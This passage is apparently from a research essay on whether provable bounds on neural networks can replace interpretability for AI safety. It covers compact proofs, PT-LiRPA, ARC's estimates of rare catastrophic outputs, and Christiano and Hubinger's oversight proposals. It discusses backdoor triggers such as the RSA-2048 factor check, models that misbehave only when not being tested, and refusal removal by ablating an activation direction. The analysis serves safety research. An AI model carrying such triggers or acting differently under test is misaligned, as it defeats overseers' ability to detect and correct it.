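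They also found that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound when proof length is held fixed. Some of the short proofs replace the matrix of attention scores with a single pattern, in which the score depends only on the size of the number attended to. Models whose matrices were closer to that pattern tended to have higher proven accuracy. This closeness explained 41 per cent of the variation in proven accuracy between models for the type of proof with the clearest trend.

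The link between understanding and proof length is less firm. The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof, and it required only a rough knowledge of how the model's parts combine. Further knowledge made the proof another 16 times shorter but lowered the proven accuracy by 25 points. The cubic proof covers every possible input, which no certificate for an image classifier does, but it leaves about 790,000 inputs on which the model might be wrong, and a rare trigger could be among them.

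### Errors that cancel in practice

The bounds weaken because the explanation leaves small errors, and the proof must assume that they combine in the worst way. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, leaving remainders that look like noise. In the model they examined most closely, the product of the remainders changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85, before a final scaling. But finding that number requires multiplying the matrices, which a shorter proof has to avoid.

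One way to avoid it is to bound the product of a row $a$ and a matrix $B$ by

$$\max_{i,j}\big[(aB)_i - (aB)_j\big] \;\le\; \sum_k |a_k| \,\max_{i,j}\,(B_{ki} - B_{kj}).$$

The absolute values discard signs, as they do in IBP. The table shows how quickly the limit grows when a proof handles the four matrices separately.

| How the proof bounds the leftover error | Limit |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices (exact) | 1.85 |
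| Use the inequality once, on partly multiplied matrices | 5.67 |
| Multiply the largest stretching factors of the four matrices | 43 |
| Use the inequality repeatedly, one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four matrices | 2,732 |

For this model, using the inequality repeatedly instead of once reduced the proven accuracy from 63.5 to 29.3 per cent. The model has only one layer, and a deeper network would have many more such products.

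Multiplying the matrices shows that the errors don't add up, but Gross and colleagues don't know why. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for this that a person could follow. If so, even a complete account of the algorithm would not give a short, tight proof, because the proof would still have to account for the noise around the algorithm. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens.

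Later work has applied compact proofs to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used them to compare rival explanations of networks that had learned the operation of a mathematical group. Its own explanation gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than the earlier ones. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how a ReLU layer, which earlier studies of these networks had treated as a black box, helps a network add numbers as on a clock face, and supports the explanation with a formal proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations, since they favour explanations that are both accurate and simple. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automatically finds circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, with provable guarantees.

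### Ranges from random samples

Giving up some certainty can tighten a bound that worst-case assumptions make too loose. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) does this with a method called PT-LiRPA. The triangles of a linear relaxation depend on the range of each neuron's input, which often comes from IBP and is too wide. PT-LiRPA instead runs random inputs from the region through the network and records the smallest and largest values each neuron receives. It then computes the linear bounds from these narrower ranges.

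In one example from the paper, the true output of a network with two inputs and two hidden layers lies between −33 and 18.9. IBP gives bounds of −56 and 32, and a linear relaxation that starts from IBP's ranges tightens these to −42 and 24.3.

The sampled ranges can be too narrow, so the guarantee has two parts. The user chooses a confidence level $\psi$ and a share $R$ of the region. According to Marzari and colleagues, a sample of

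$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(1-\psi)}{\ln R}$$

inputs is enough for a neuron's range to hold, with probability $\psi$, on at least the share $R$ of the region. If both are 99 per cent, this gives 459 inputs. (The formula is exact for one end of the range. Covering both ends at once takes about 660.) All neurons have to be right together, so the number per neuron rises with the size of the network. For 1,000 neurons, the paper's formula gives about 1.15 million. Marzari and colleagues also use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large and small values, to estimate how far the true extremes might lie outside the sampled ones.

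With at least 99 per cent confidence, PT-LiRPA certified pixel changes up to 3.31 times as large as one earlier probabilistic method did, and up to 2.26 times as large as another. The largest gain over fully sound methods was 3.62-fold. PT-LiRPA also answered difficult problems from the annual verification competition that the sound verifiers had left unresolved.

However, the guarantee allows a small part of the region to break the bound, so PT-LiRPA can miss the same failure that conformal prediction misses in the 64-input neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(s \cdot x - 63)$. In a million random inputs, the highest value of $s \cdot x$ will be about 40, so the sampled range for the neuron's input ends near −23, and PT-LiRPA would treat the neuron as always off. Marzari and colleagues consider it an advantage that one isolated failure does not make a whole region count as unsafe, but that failure could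 be a planted trigger.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano leads, also gives up proof, but it wants estimates that take account of failures no sample would contain. ARC has described its work as "trying to combine mechanistic interpretability and formal verification". Suppose a program can recognise catastrophic outputs, and we can state how inputs arise. ARC would like to estimate

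$$P(\text{the model's output is catastrophic})$$

from the weights, without finding an input that causes a catastrophe.

A network's structure can let us estimate the probability of a failure too rare to find by sampling. Suppose a model does harm exactly when five features are active together, and each is active on one per cent of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of harm is $0.01^5$, or one in ten billion. A tester would need about ten billion random inputs to see one failure, but a few thousand are enough to measure how often each feature is active. ARC calls the assumption behind this calculation the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as independent until we learn of a connection between them.

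The same presumption avoids the build-up of errors that spoiled the compact proofs. Let $n$ errors each be either $+e$ or $-e$. Then

$$\text{worst total} = n\,e, \qquad \text{typical total} \approx \sqrt{n}\,e.$$

An adversary who chooses the sign of each of 10,000 errors of size 0.01 can make them total 100. If the signs are independent and equally likely, the total has a standard deviation of 1, and the chance that it exceeds 5 is less than one in a million. In a deep network, this gap between the worst case and the typical case multiplies from layer to layer. For the random rotations of 4,096 numbers discussed earlier, IBP's radius grows 51-fold at each layer, while the typical error stays the same size.

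ARC's estimates pass through the network one layer at a time, as IBP does, but carry a statistical summary of the activations instead of an interval for each. A simple summary is the average of each activation and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far two activations rise and fall together. In the $|x|$ network, let $x$ follow a standard normal distribution. The hidden values $p$ and $q$ each average 0.40, so the output averages 0.80, which is correct. Treating $p$ and $q$ as independent gives an output variance of 0.68. The true variance is 0.36, because $p$ and $q$ are never positive together. Including their covariance accounts for this and gives 0.36.

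A summary of this kind also gives a nonzero probability to the rare trigger that PT-LiRPA misses. For random inputs to the 64-input neuron, $s \cdot x$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 8. A normal distribution with these values puts the probability of exceeding 63 at about $2 \times 10^{-15}$, some 30,000 times the true probability of $2^{-64}$. With a more detailed summary, we can multiply the probabilities of the 64 terms in the sum, which gives exactly $2^{-64}$ because the terms are independent.

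More detailed summaries use cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with averages and covariances. The higher cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a normal distribution. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes the general procedure as alternating between an exact step of the computation and a simplification that keeps the summary from growing too large. IBP alternates in a similar way, but its simplification always encloses the true values. A statistical summary can be wrong in either direction, so it gives an estimate, not a bound.

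In Hubinger's relaxed adversarial training, an overseer has to judge how likely the model is to misbehave. ARC is trying to compute that probability from the weights.

### Estimates compared with sampling

In early experiments, Wu and Hilton (2025) tried several ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs. Methods that used the network's internals beat plain random sampling, as the talk *Low probability estimation* also reports, but importance sampling gave the best estimates. Importance sampling draws inputs likely to produce the rare output, then corrects for having drawn them too often. Because it has to find such inputs, it would fail on a trigger that nobody can construct.

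Eric Neyman's *ARC progress update* (2025) explains that ARC then narrowed its goal to outperforming random sampling. It also introduces the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that reasoning from a network's structure can always estimate a quantity at least as well as sampling. The conjecture assumes that the estimator also has a record of how training or some other process selected the weights. If it is true, one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without playing them against each other.

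ARC's first clear success came in May 2026, for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of ReLU networks on normally distributed inputs. Their largest networks had 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, the squared error of their best methods was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

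A theorem in the paper shows that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, the method reaches the same accuracy as sampling with less computation, by a factor proportional to the number of neurons per layer. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, although the experiments used ReLUs. The comparison counts arithmetic operations, not running time. In the current software, minor operations take up most of the running time, but Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this.

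The experiment on rare outputs bears more directly on safety. Wu and colleagues took 205 random networks with four hidden layers and estimated how often a neuron in the last hidden layer would exceed a threshold. Their method used about as much arithmetic as running 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than one in 5,695. Their method had a typical error of less than 30 per cent for events 100 times rarer, about one in 570,000, and remained better than every alternative tested down to nearly one in 57 million.

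These results all concern random networks that have not been trained. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but took slightly more computation than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, from random to trained networks, to be much harder. Depth remains a problem even for random networks, and ARC ran a public contest on it in 2026. *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026) describes an entry, written with AI assistance, that is meant to keep the method stable over 32 layers.

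### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, which announced his return as executive director in August 2026, Christiano says that the plan depends mainly on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation, including a neural network's success at its task, has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained surprising results in the end. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. If so, a search like the one that trains a network could also produce an explanation of it. He gives the second bet less than even odds.

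Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals are to find explanations for trained networks automatically and efficiently, to do this for models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions about a model's behaviour that cannot be answered by sampling. His estimate is a personal judgement, and the results so far do little to test it because they concern random networks. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

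He thinks the work is worthwhile because he sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives, in which case ARC would be a backup. He estimates that its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

### Hidden structure

An estimate that assumes independence can be badly wrong if the network contains an unnoticed connection. Suppose the five features in the earlier example all respond to the same hidden trigger, which is present in one per cent of inputs. Assuming independence still gives a probability of one in ten billion, but the model does harm on one input in a hundred. Even a correlation of 0.01 between each pair of the 10,000 errors raises the standard deviation of their total from 1 to about 10.

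Random weights are unlikely to contain such a connection, but training selects weights for their combined effect, and someone who plants a backdoor chooses them deliberately. IBP does not have this weakness, because its bounds hold whether or not the network contains a hidden connection.

ARC replies that the presumption of independence alone is not enough for a trained network. Wu and colleagues propose to split the weights into a structured part, which training selected because it lowers the loss, and a random part. An explanation would describe the structured part, and the presumption would apply only to the random part. They expect that finding the structure will require a record of training or, if an adversary designed the network, of how the adversary chose the weights. In the example, training would have linked the five features for some reason, and the record might show when and why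 the link appeared.

This would help a developer who trained the model and kept the record, but not someone who received only the weights. It also relies on Christiano's less certain bet, because the explanation has to include the harmful connection even if that connection has little effect on the training loss. Nobody has yet shown that ARC's methods can do this in a trained network.

The estimates may not have to be very accurate, though. A model that behaves well only when it believes it is being tested will sometimes mistake a test for real use. Its probability of catastrophe on test inputs would then be far higher than that of a model with no plan to misbehave, and a rough estimate might be enough to distinguish the two. But if the model makes this mistake only once in a trillion inputs, the estimate has to be reliable for probabilities that small. In the experiment with random networks,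 the method's advantage over the alternatives ended at probabilities of around one in 57 million.

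## Arguments over whether a bound can replace understanding

The main argument for using bounds in place of understanding is that a program can check a bound without anyone knowing what the neurons represent. The main objection is that a bound can prove only properties that someone has specified, and nobody has specified what counts as unacceptable behaviour for a capable AI system.

### The case for substitution

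Training can make a transparency tool unreliable, but not a sound bound. Christiano warned in 2018 that if developers repeatedly use a transparency tool to find possible failures and train the model until the tool shows none, they might remove the failures people can understand and leave the ones they cannot. Unless the developers were very confident in their methods, he would treat even one potential catastrophe as a near miss and a reason to rework the project. A sound bound never falls below the true worst case, whatever the weights are, so training cannot push it below the permitted limit while a real failure remains.

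Developers might also need to prove only an easy property. Christiano wants to exclude malign failures, in which a model turns its abilities against human values. He would tolerate benign ones, in which it meets a new situation and merely behaves strangely. If a model satisfies the specification with room to spare, even a loose bound can prove it, as long as

$$\text{true worst case} + \text{relaxation gap} < \text{limit}.$$

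In the $|x|$ network, for example, IBP can prove that the output stays below 2.5, but not that it stays below 1.2.

Setting the limit well above a network's true range cannot make up for how loose the bounds are on an untrained network. For the random ReLU network with ten layers of 4,096 neurons, the limit would have to be more than a trillion times the true range. Training must first shrink the gap between the bound and the true range, as it does in small image classifiers. Christiano's argument assumes that developers are free to train for this.

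It is less clear how far a capable model is from unacceptable behaviour. A random network never deceives its overseers because it can't do anything competently, but a capable model has the abilities that deception requires and uses them for other things. Abbas and colleagues cut Llama-2-7B-chat's refusal rate on harmful requests to about 20 per cent by removing a single direction from its activations. In that model, at least, acceptable and unacceptable behaviour were not far apart for an adversary who can edit activations.

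The line between malign and benign failures can also blur. Christiano imagines a system that predicts a person's preferences and then searches all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A slight error in the prediction looks benign, but it makes a powerful search work against what the person wants. He hopes to draw a sharper line by asking for corrigible behaviour instead of optimal behaviour, though he called this hope highly speculative. A corrigible system accepts and assists correction. Rohin Shah, reviewing the proposal in the Alignment Newsletter, also understood it as aiming to avoid catastrophic failures of corrigibility, not all catastrophes.

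### No formula for unacceptable behaviour

Researchers who certify image classifiers can easily specify correct behavior. Each test photograph comes with a label, and the region around it is so small that the right label cannot change, so the classifier must keep that label throughout the region. But dangerous inputs need not resemble any known example. Once the region includes unfamiliar inputs, the right answer varies from one to the next, and the specification has to be a rule that decides for every input $x$ whether an output $y$ is acceptable. In their adversarial training, Ziegler and colleagues did not limit the adversary to small changes, and they had people decide what counted as a failure. But their method only searched for failures and could not prove that none remained.

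Some systems have a rule that is easy to write, such as a maximum voltage for a controller. But if a program can check the rule quickly, developers can also check each output before it takes effect and block any that break the rule. A proof in advance then adds only the assurance that no output will ever need to be blocked. That assurance matters for an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air, but much less for a chatbot. Proofs would be most valuable where checking every output takes too much time or computation, but those are also the cases where the rule is hardest to write.

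Shah adds that the rule cannot be based on outcomes alone. If the adversary may choose any environment a computer could simulate, then for every outcome classified as catastrophic, some environment produces it whatever the model does, so no model could pass. Developers must either restrict the possible environments or include in the rule whether the model's actions would knowingly lead to harm.

Relaxed adversaries create a further problem because a checker has to judge activation patterns that no input produces. Suppose a hospital's model may tell a pharmacist the lethal dose of a drug but must not tell an anonymous visitor. With a real prompt, the checker can look at who is asking. If the adversary chooses activations at a middle layer, there may be no matching prompt, and the checker must know what the activations mean to decide whether they represent a pharmacist or a visitor. The problem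 does not arise for image classifiers because their specification refers only to the output scores.

### Three ways around the missing formula

Christiano thought the missing specification looked unfixable at first, more so than the amount of computation that proofs require. He proposed three ways around it.

One way to get a specification is to train a model of the overseer, the person or group whose judgement decides what is acceptable. Nobody has to run this model after deployment, so it can be much slower than the system it judges. Verification would then transfer the reliability of the slow model to the fast system. But the proof is only as reliable as the slow model. The slow model probably also has many layers, and the intervals can widen as they pass through them.

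A learned judge also brings back the danger that sound bounds were supposed to avoid, because training may favour harmful outputs that the judge misrates. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a main AI system is more likely to exploit a helper system in this way if the helper supplies the training signal, if the main system understands its situation, or if the main system has more resources to develop an exploit. Certified training against a learned judge uses the judge as a training signal, so it is among the riskier arrangements.

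Another proposal builds the judge in stages by amplification, in which a person consults a model while answering. Suppose developers trust a weak model $M_0$ that imitates careful human reasoning. A procedure that consults $M_0$ many times forms a stronger judge, and developers verify a model $M_1$ against this judge before trusting it. Consulting $M_1$ then gives a still stronger judge, and the process repeats.

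Errors in $M_0$ carry over to every later model in the chain, so developers need some other reason to trust $M_0$. Christiano suggests restricting it to a narrow range of questions, keeping it weak, or starting from a simple, explicit core of reasoning without a human. The judge's size is another difficulty, because a procedure that calls a model a thousand times contains a thousand copies of it, and the intervals would have to pass through all of them.

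Christiano's remaining proposal is the relaxed catastrophe check mentioned earlier, which needs no specification in the usual sense. Extending the check to the enlarged attack set requires deciding how it should treat patterns that match no input, as with the pharmacist. Shah wrote that he could see some ways to use a catastrophe checker but did not understand the specific method Christiano had in mind. In a similar spirit, ARC now plans to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. That plan relies on explanations of the network, which a certificate was supposed to make unnecessary.

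Christiano expected each of the three techniques to be a partial solution that would need to work alongside other methods. He thought all three were more promising if the overseer is much smarter than the model being trained.

### What it costs to consult the specification

In a comment on Christiano's 2018 post, Shah called the specification problem a likely deal-breaker for verification on its own, and he repeated nearly the same objection in the newsletter. He thought that passing guarantees from one model to another was possible in theory but would take a lot of resources. Most verification methods require fast, unlimited access to the specification, but an amplified overseer takes a long time to make each judgement. With only a limited number of judgements, developers would also have to extrapolate the specification to all possible inputs.

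Christiano replied that the important comparison is with the model's own speed. If the specification takes somewhat more compute to run than the model, the compute needed for verification should increase only somewhat. Shah accepted this and said that he had probably been imagining a very fast model. He then restated his concern in terms of queries, saying that a worst-case guarantee might need orders of magnitude more of them than training does, and that the ratio would get worse in more complex environments.

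Christiano doubted that this holds in general. He argued that verification might add little to the computation needed for training if the property is easy to satisfy and the useful behaviour is hard enough to take up nearly all of the model's capacity. A property is easy in this sense if a random model has it, or if some model close to any given model has it. Shah agreed that his concern was not a clear obstruction.

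The objection is strongest when the judge is a person. A million judgements at one minute each would take about eight years of full-time work, and developers would then have to learn the specification from those judgements and trust it on all other inputs. The objection about queries applies less to interval methods when the judge is a network, because IBP covers all inputs in a single computation through both networks instead of consulting the judge about each one. The resulting bounds are looser, however.

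Christiano's reply is still largely untested, because every wrong label counts as a failure in the experiments on image classifiers. Testing it would mean certifying a property that most networks satisfy anyway, on a model that needs nearly all its capacity for something else.

### Convincing an overseer

Hubinger's argument for transparency starts from what an overseer would need in order to approve a model. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, he breaks the overseer's task into four requirements. With $\varepsilon$ for the highest risk that developers will tolerate, they are:

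1. If the overseer puts the risk of unacceptable behaviour in deployment below $\varepsilon$, the true risk is below $\varepsilon$.
2. If the true risk is above $\varepsilon$, some pseudo-input would convince the overseer of this.
3. The adversary can find that pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
4. Training can find, without too much difficulty, a model whose risk the overseer confidently puts below $\varepsilon$.

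An overseer who is highly uncertain about every model by default makes the adversary's job easier, because a plausible failure is then enough to block approval. But the overseer will also reject good models unless something removes the doubt. Hubinger therefore considers the last requirement the most critical, which is that there must be a competitive model that is acceptable and transparent enough for the overseer to see that it is. If no method can make models that transparent, he gives the scheme little chance of working. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, added that ordinary training may not produce such models, in which case models might almost never pass the check.

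A certificate could remove the overseer's doubt about any property the overseer can state. It would also avoid a weakness in Hubinger's design, in which the overseer consults the model under examination and may share its faults. Hubinger suggests using an earlier version that the developers already trust, but checking a certificate doesn't require a trusted model, because the checking program only repeats arithmetic.

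Nor does the certificate have to cover every input, because Hubinger asks for a low risk and not for zero risk. If the model provably behaves acceptably on a region $R$, then

$$P(\text{unacceptable behaviour}) \le P(x \notin R).$$

Suppose one deployment input in a billion lies outside $R$, and the model receives a million inputs a day. On average, an input outside $R$ arrives about every three years. But the overseer has to know this frequency, and it can change suddenly if, for example, someone publishes the factors of RSA-2048.

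Developers can state some useful properties without formally defining bad behaviour. To guard against a model that misbehaves after a certain date, they could try to prove that its answer stays the same whatever date the prompt contains. This property resembles the specification for images, with dates in place of pixel changes. But it covers only triggers that somebody has thought of, and a useful model sometimes has to give different answers on different dates.

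Hubinger suggests verifying a simpler property that would rule out deception, such as myopia. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, for example closeness to the answer a large group of people consulting one another would give, rather than by the output's consequences. An interval bound might prove that the output hardly changes when the activations that represent consequences vary over their whole range, but someone would first have to find those activations. The bound could then replace part of the work of checking how the model uses them, but not the work of interpreting them.

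### The RSA-2048 model under four methods

The RSA-2048 model shows how the methods differ. As before, the activation $v$ is 10 when the factor check succeeds and 0 otherwise, and the later layers cause harm proportional to $\mathrm{ReLU}(v-5)$.

| Method | Result | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Search over inputs | Finds no failure | The search could succeed only if it had the factors |
| LAT | Finds a failure if it raises $v$ above 5 | The perturbation limit is large enough, the search gets past the flat stretch below 5, and developers recognise the harm |
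| Interval certificate over all inputs | Cannot certify the original model, but would rule out the trigger in a retrained one | Developers have a formula for the harm, and a useful model exists with tight enough bounds |
| Inspection of internals | Finds the factor check and its link to the harm | The tools represent the network faithfully, and the inspector recognises what it computes |

LAT may find the failure without removing it. Suppose the adversary can change $v$ by at most 6, and training moves the threshold from 5 to 7 in response. The later layers then compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(v-7)$, which stays at 0 throughout the attack. When the input contains the real factors, $v$ rises to 10 and the model still does harm.

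IBP puts $v$ between 0 and 10, which gives an upper bound of 5 on harm. This bound is too high to certify the model, but it does not prove that a trigger exists. If we replace the RSA number with a prime of the same length, there are no nontrivial factors to find and the model is harmless. IBP would most likely give the same bounds, because it bounds each digit of a product separately and does not distinguish primes from other numbers.

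The certificate is more informative when it succeeds. If developers retrain the model until IBP proves that the harm is zero on every possible input, they have ruled out the factors, the date and every other trigger without having to think of any of them. The other three methods could establish this only if they were exhaustive. Nobody has produced such a certificate for a language model, and it would cover only the kinds of harm that the formula captures. A model that does mathematics may also need the factor check for legitimate work, in which case the proof has to show that $v$ does not influence harmful outputs even though $v$ remains in the model.

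Inspection needs no formula, because a person who sees that a factor check controls a harmful behaviour can judge the danger directly. Christiano argues that a model that fails malignly under some condition must, in some sense, test for that condition during training, so there should be something for an inspector to see. The factor check would run on ordinary training text and fail each time, so an inspector could study it without seeing it succeed.

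He also argues that the harmful behaviour has to use parts of the model that are useful in training, since good performance in training is what makes those parts intelligent. Shah was sympathetic but not confident, and pointed out that probably no one can guarantee that a transparency tool reveals every failure in an understandable form. For example, a model could store a scrambled version of the trigger. An inspector might still notice that some condition changes the behaviour, but would not know which inputs satisfy it.

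### Two conditions that pull apart

Christiano requires that a good model can easily withstand every pseudo-input and that an adversary can easily find a pseudo-input on which a bad model fails. Enlarging the set of pseudo-inputs can only make the first requirement harder to meet. It helps the adversary only if the larger set is also easier to search, as an interval box is.

The hospital model shows how the set of capable models that pass can become empty. Let $r$ be 1 if someone asks for a lethal dose, let $a$ be 1 if that person is a pharmacist, and let both be 0 otherwise. The model gives the dose when

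$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(r + a - 1)$$

is positive, which requires both. Now an adversary takes a visitor's prompt, with $r = 1$ and $a = 0$, and raises $a$ to 1. The model gives the dose, and a checker that looks only at the prompt counts this as a failure. To pass, the model would have to refuse whatever the value of $a$. If $a$ is the only difference between the two cases, it then has to refuse pharmacists as well. IBP has the same problem, because its intervals do not record which prompt goes with which value of $a$.

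Limiting the size of the perturbation does not separate useful distinctions from hidden triggers, because the limit measures only distance. Suppose the model represents a pharmacist by $a = 10$ and gives the dose only if $a$ exceeds 5. An adversary who can change activations by at most 4 cannot make the model treat a visitor as a pharmacist, but also cannot set off the factor check in the RSA-2048 model, because $v$ has to exceed 5 too. With a limit of 6, both changes are possible.

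Pseudo-inputs described in words avoid this conflict. An overseer given "a pharmacist asks for a lethal dose" can see that the answer is acceptable, because the description includes the situation. For activation patterns to have the same advantage, someone must work out what situation each pattern represents. That would allow an attack set large enough to include the factor check and still fair to the hospital model, but it requires the understanding that the bound was meant to replace.

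Even with a well-chosen attack set, there may be no capable model that passes. *low vs high stakes alignment* raises this possibility after describing a trigger consisting of a solution to a hard logical formula. As a fallback, it suggests a fast catastrophe detector that may raise a few false alarms, in the hope that a model behaves anomalously when it is about to cause a catastrophe. Developers could use this detector with a model that no verifier will certify, but it would have to recognise a hidden trigger the first time the trigger fires.
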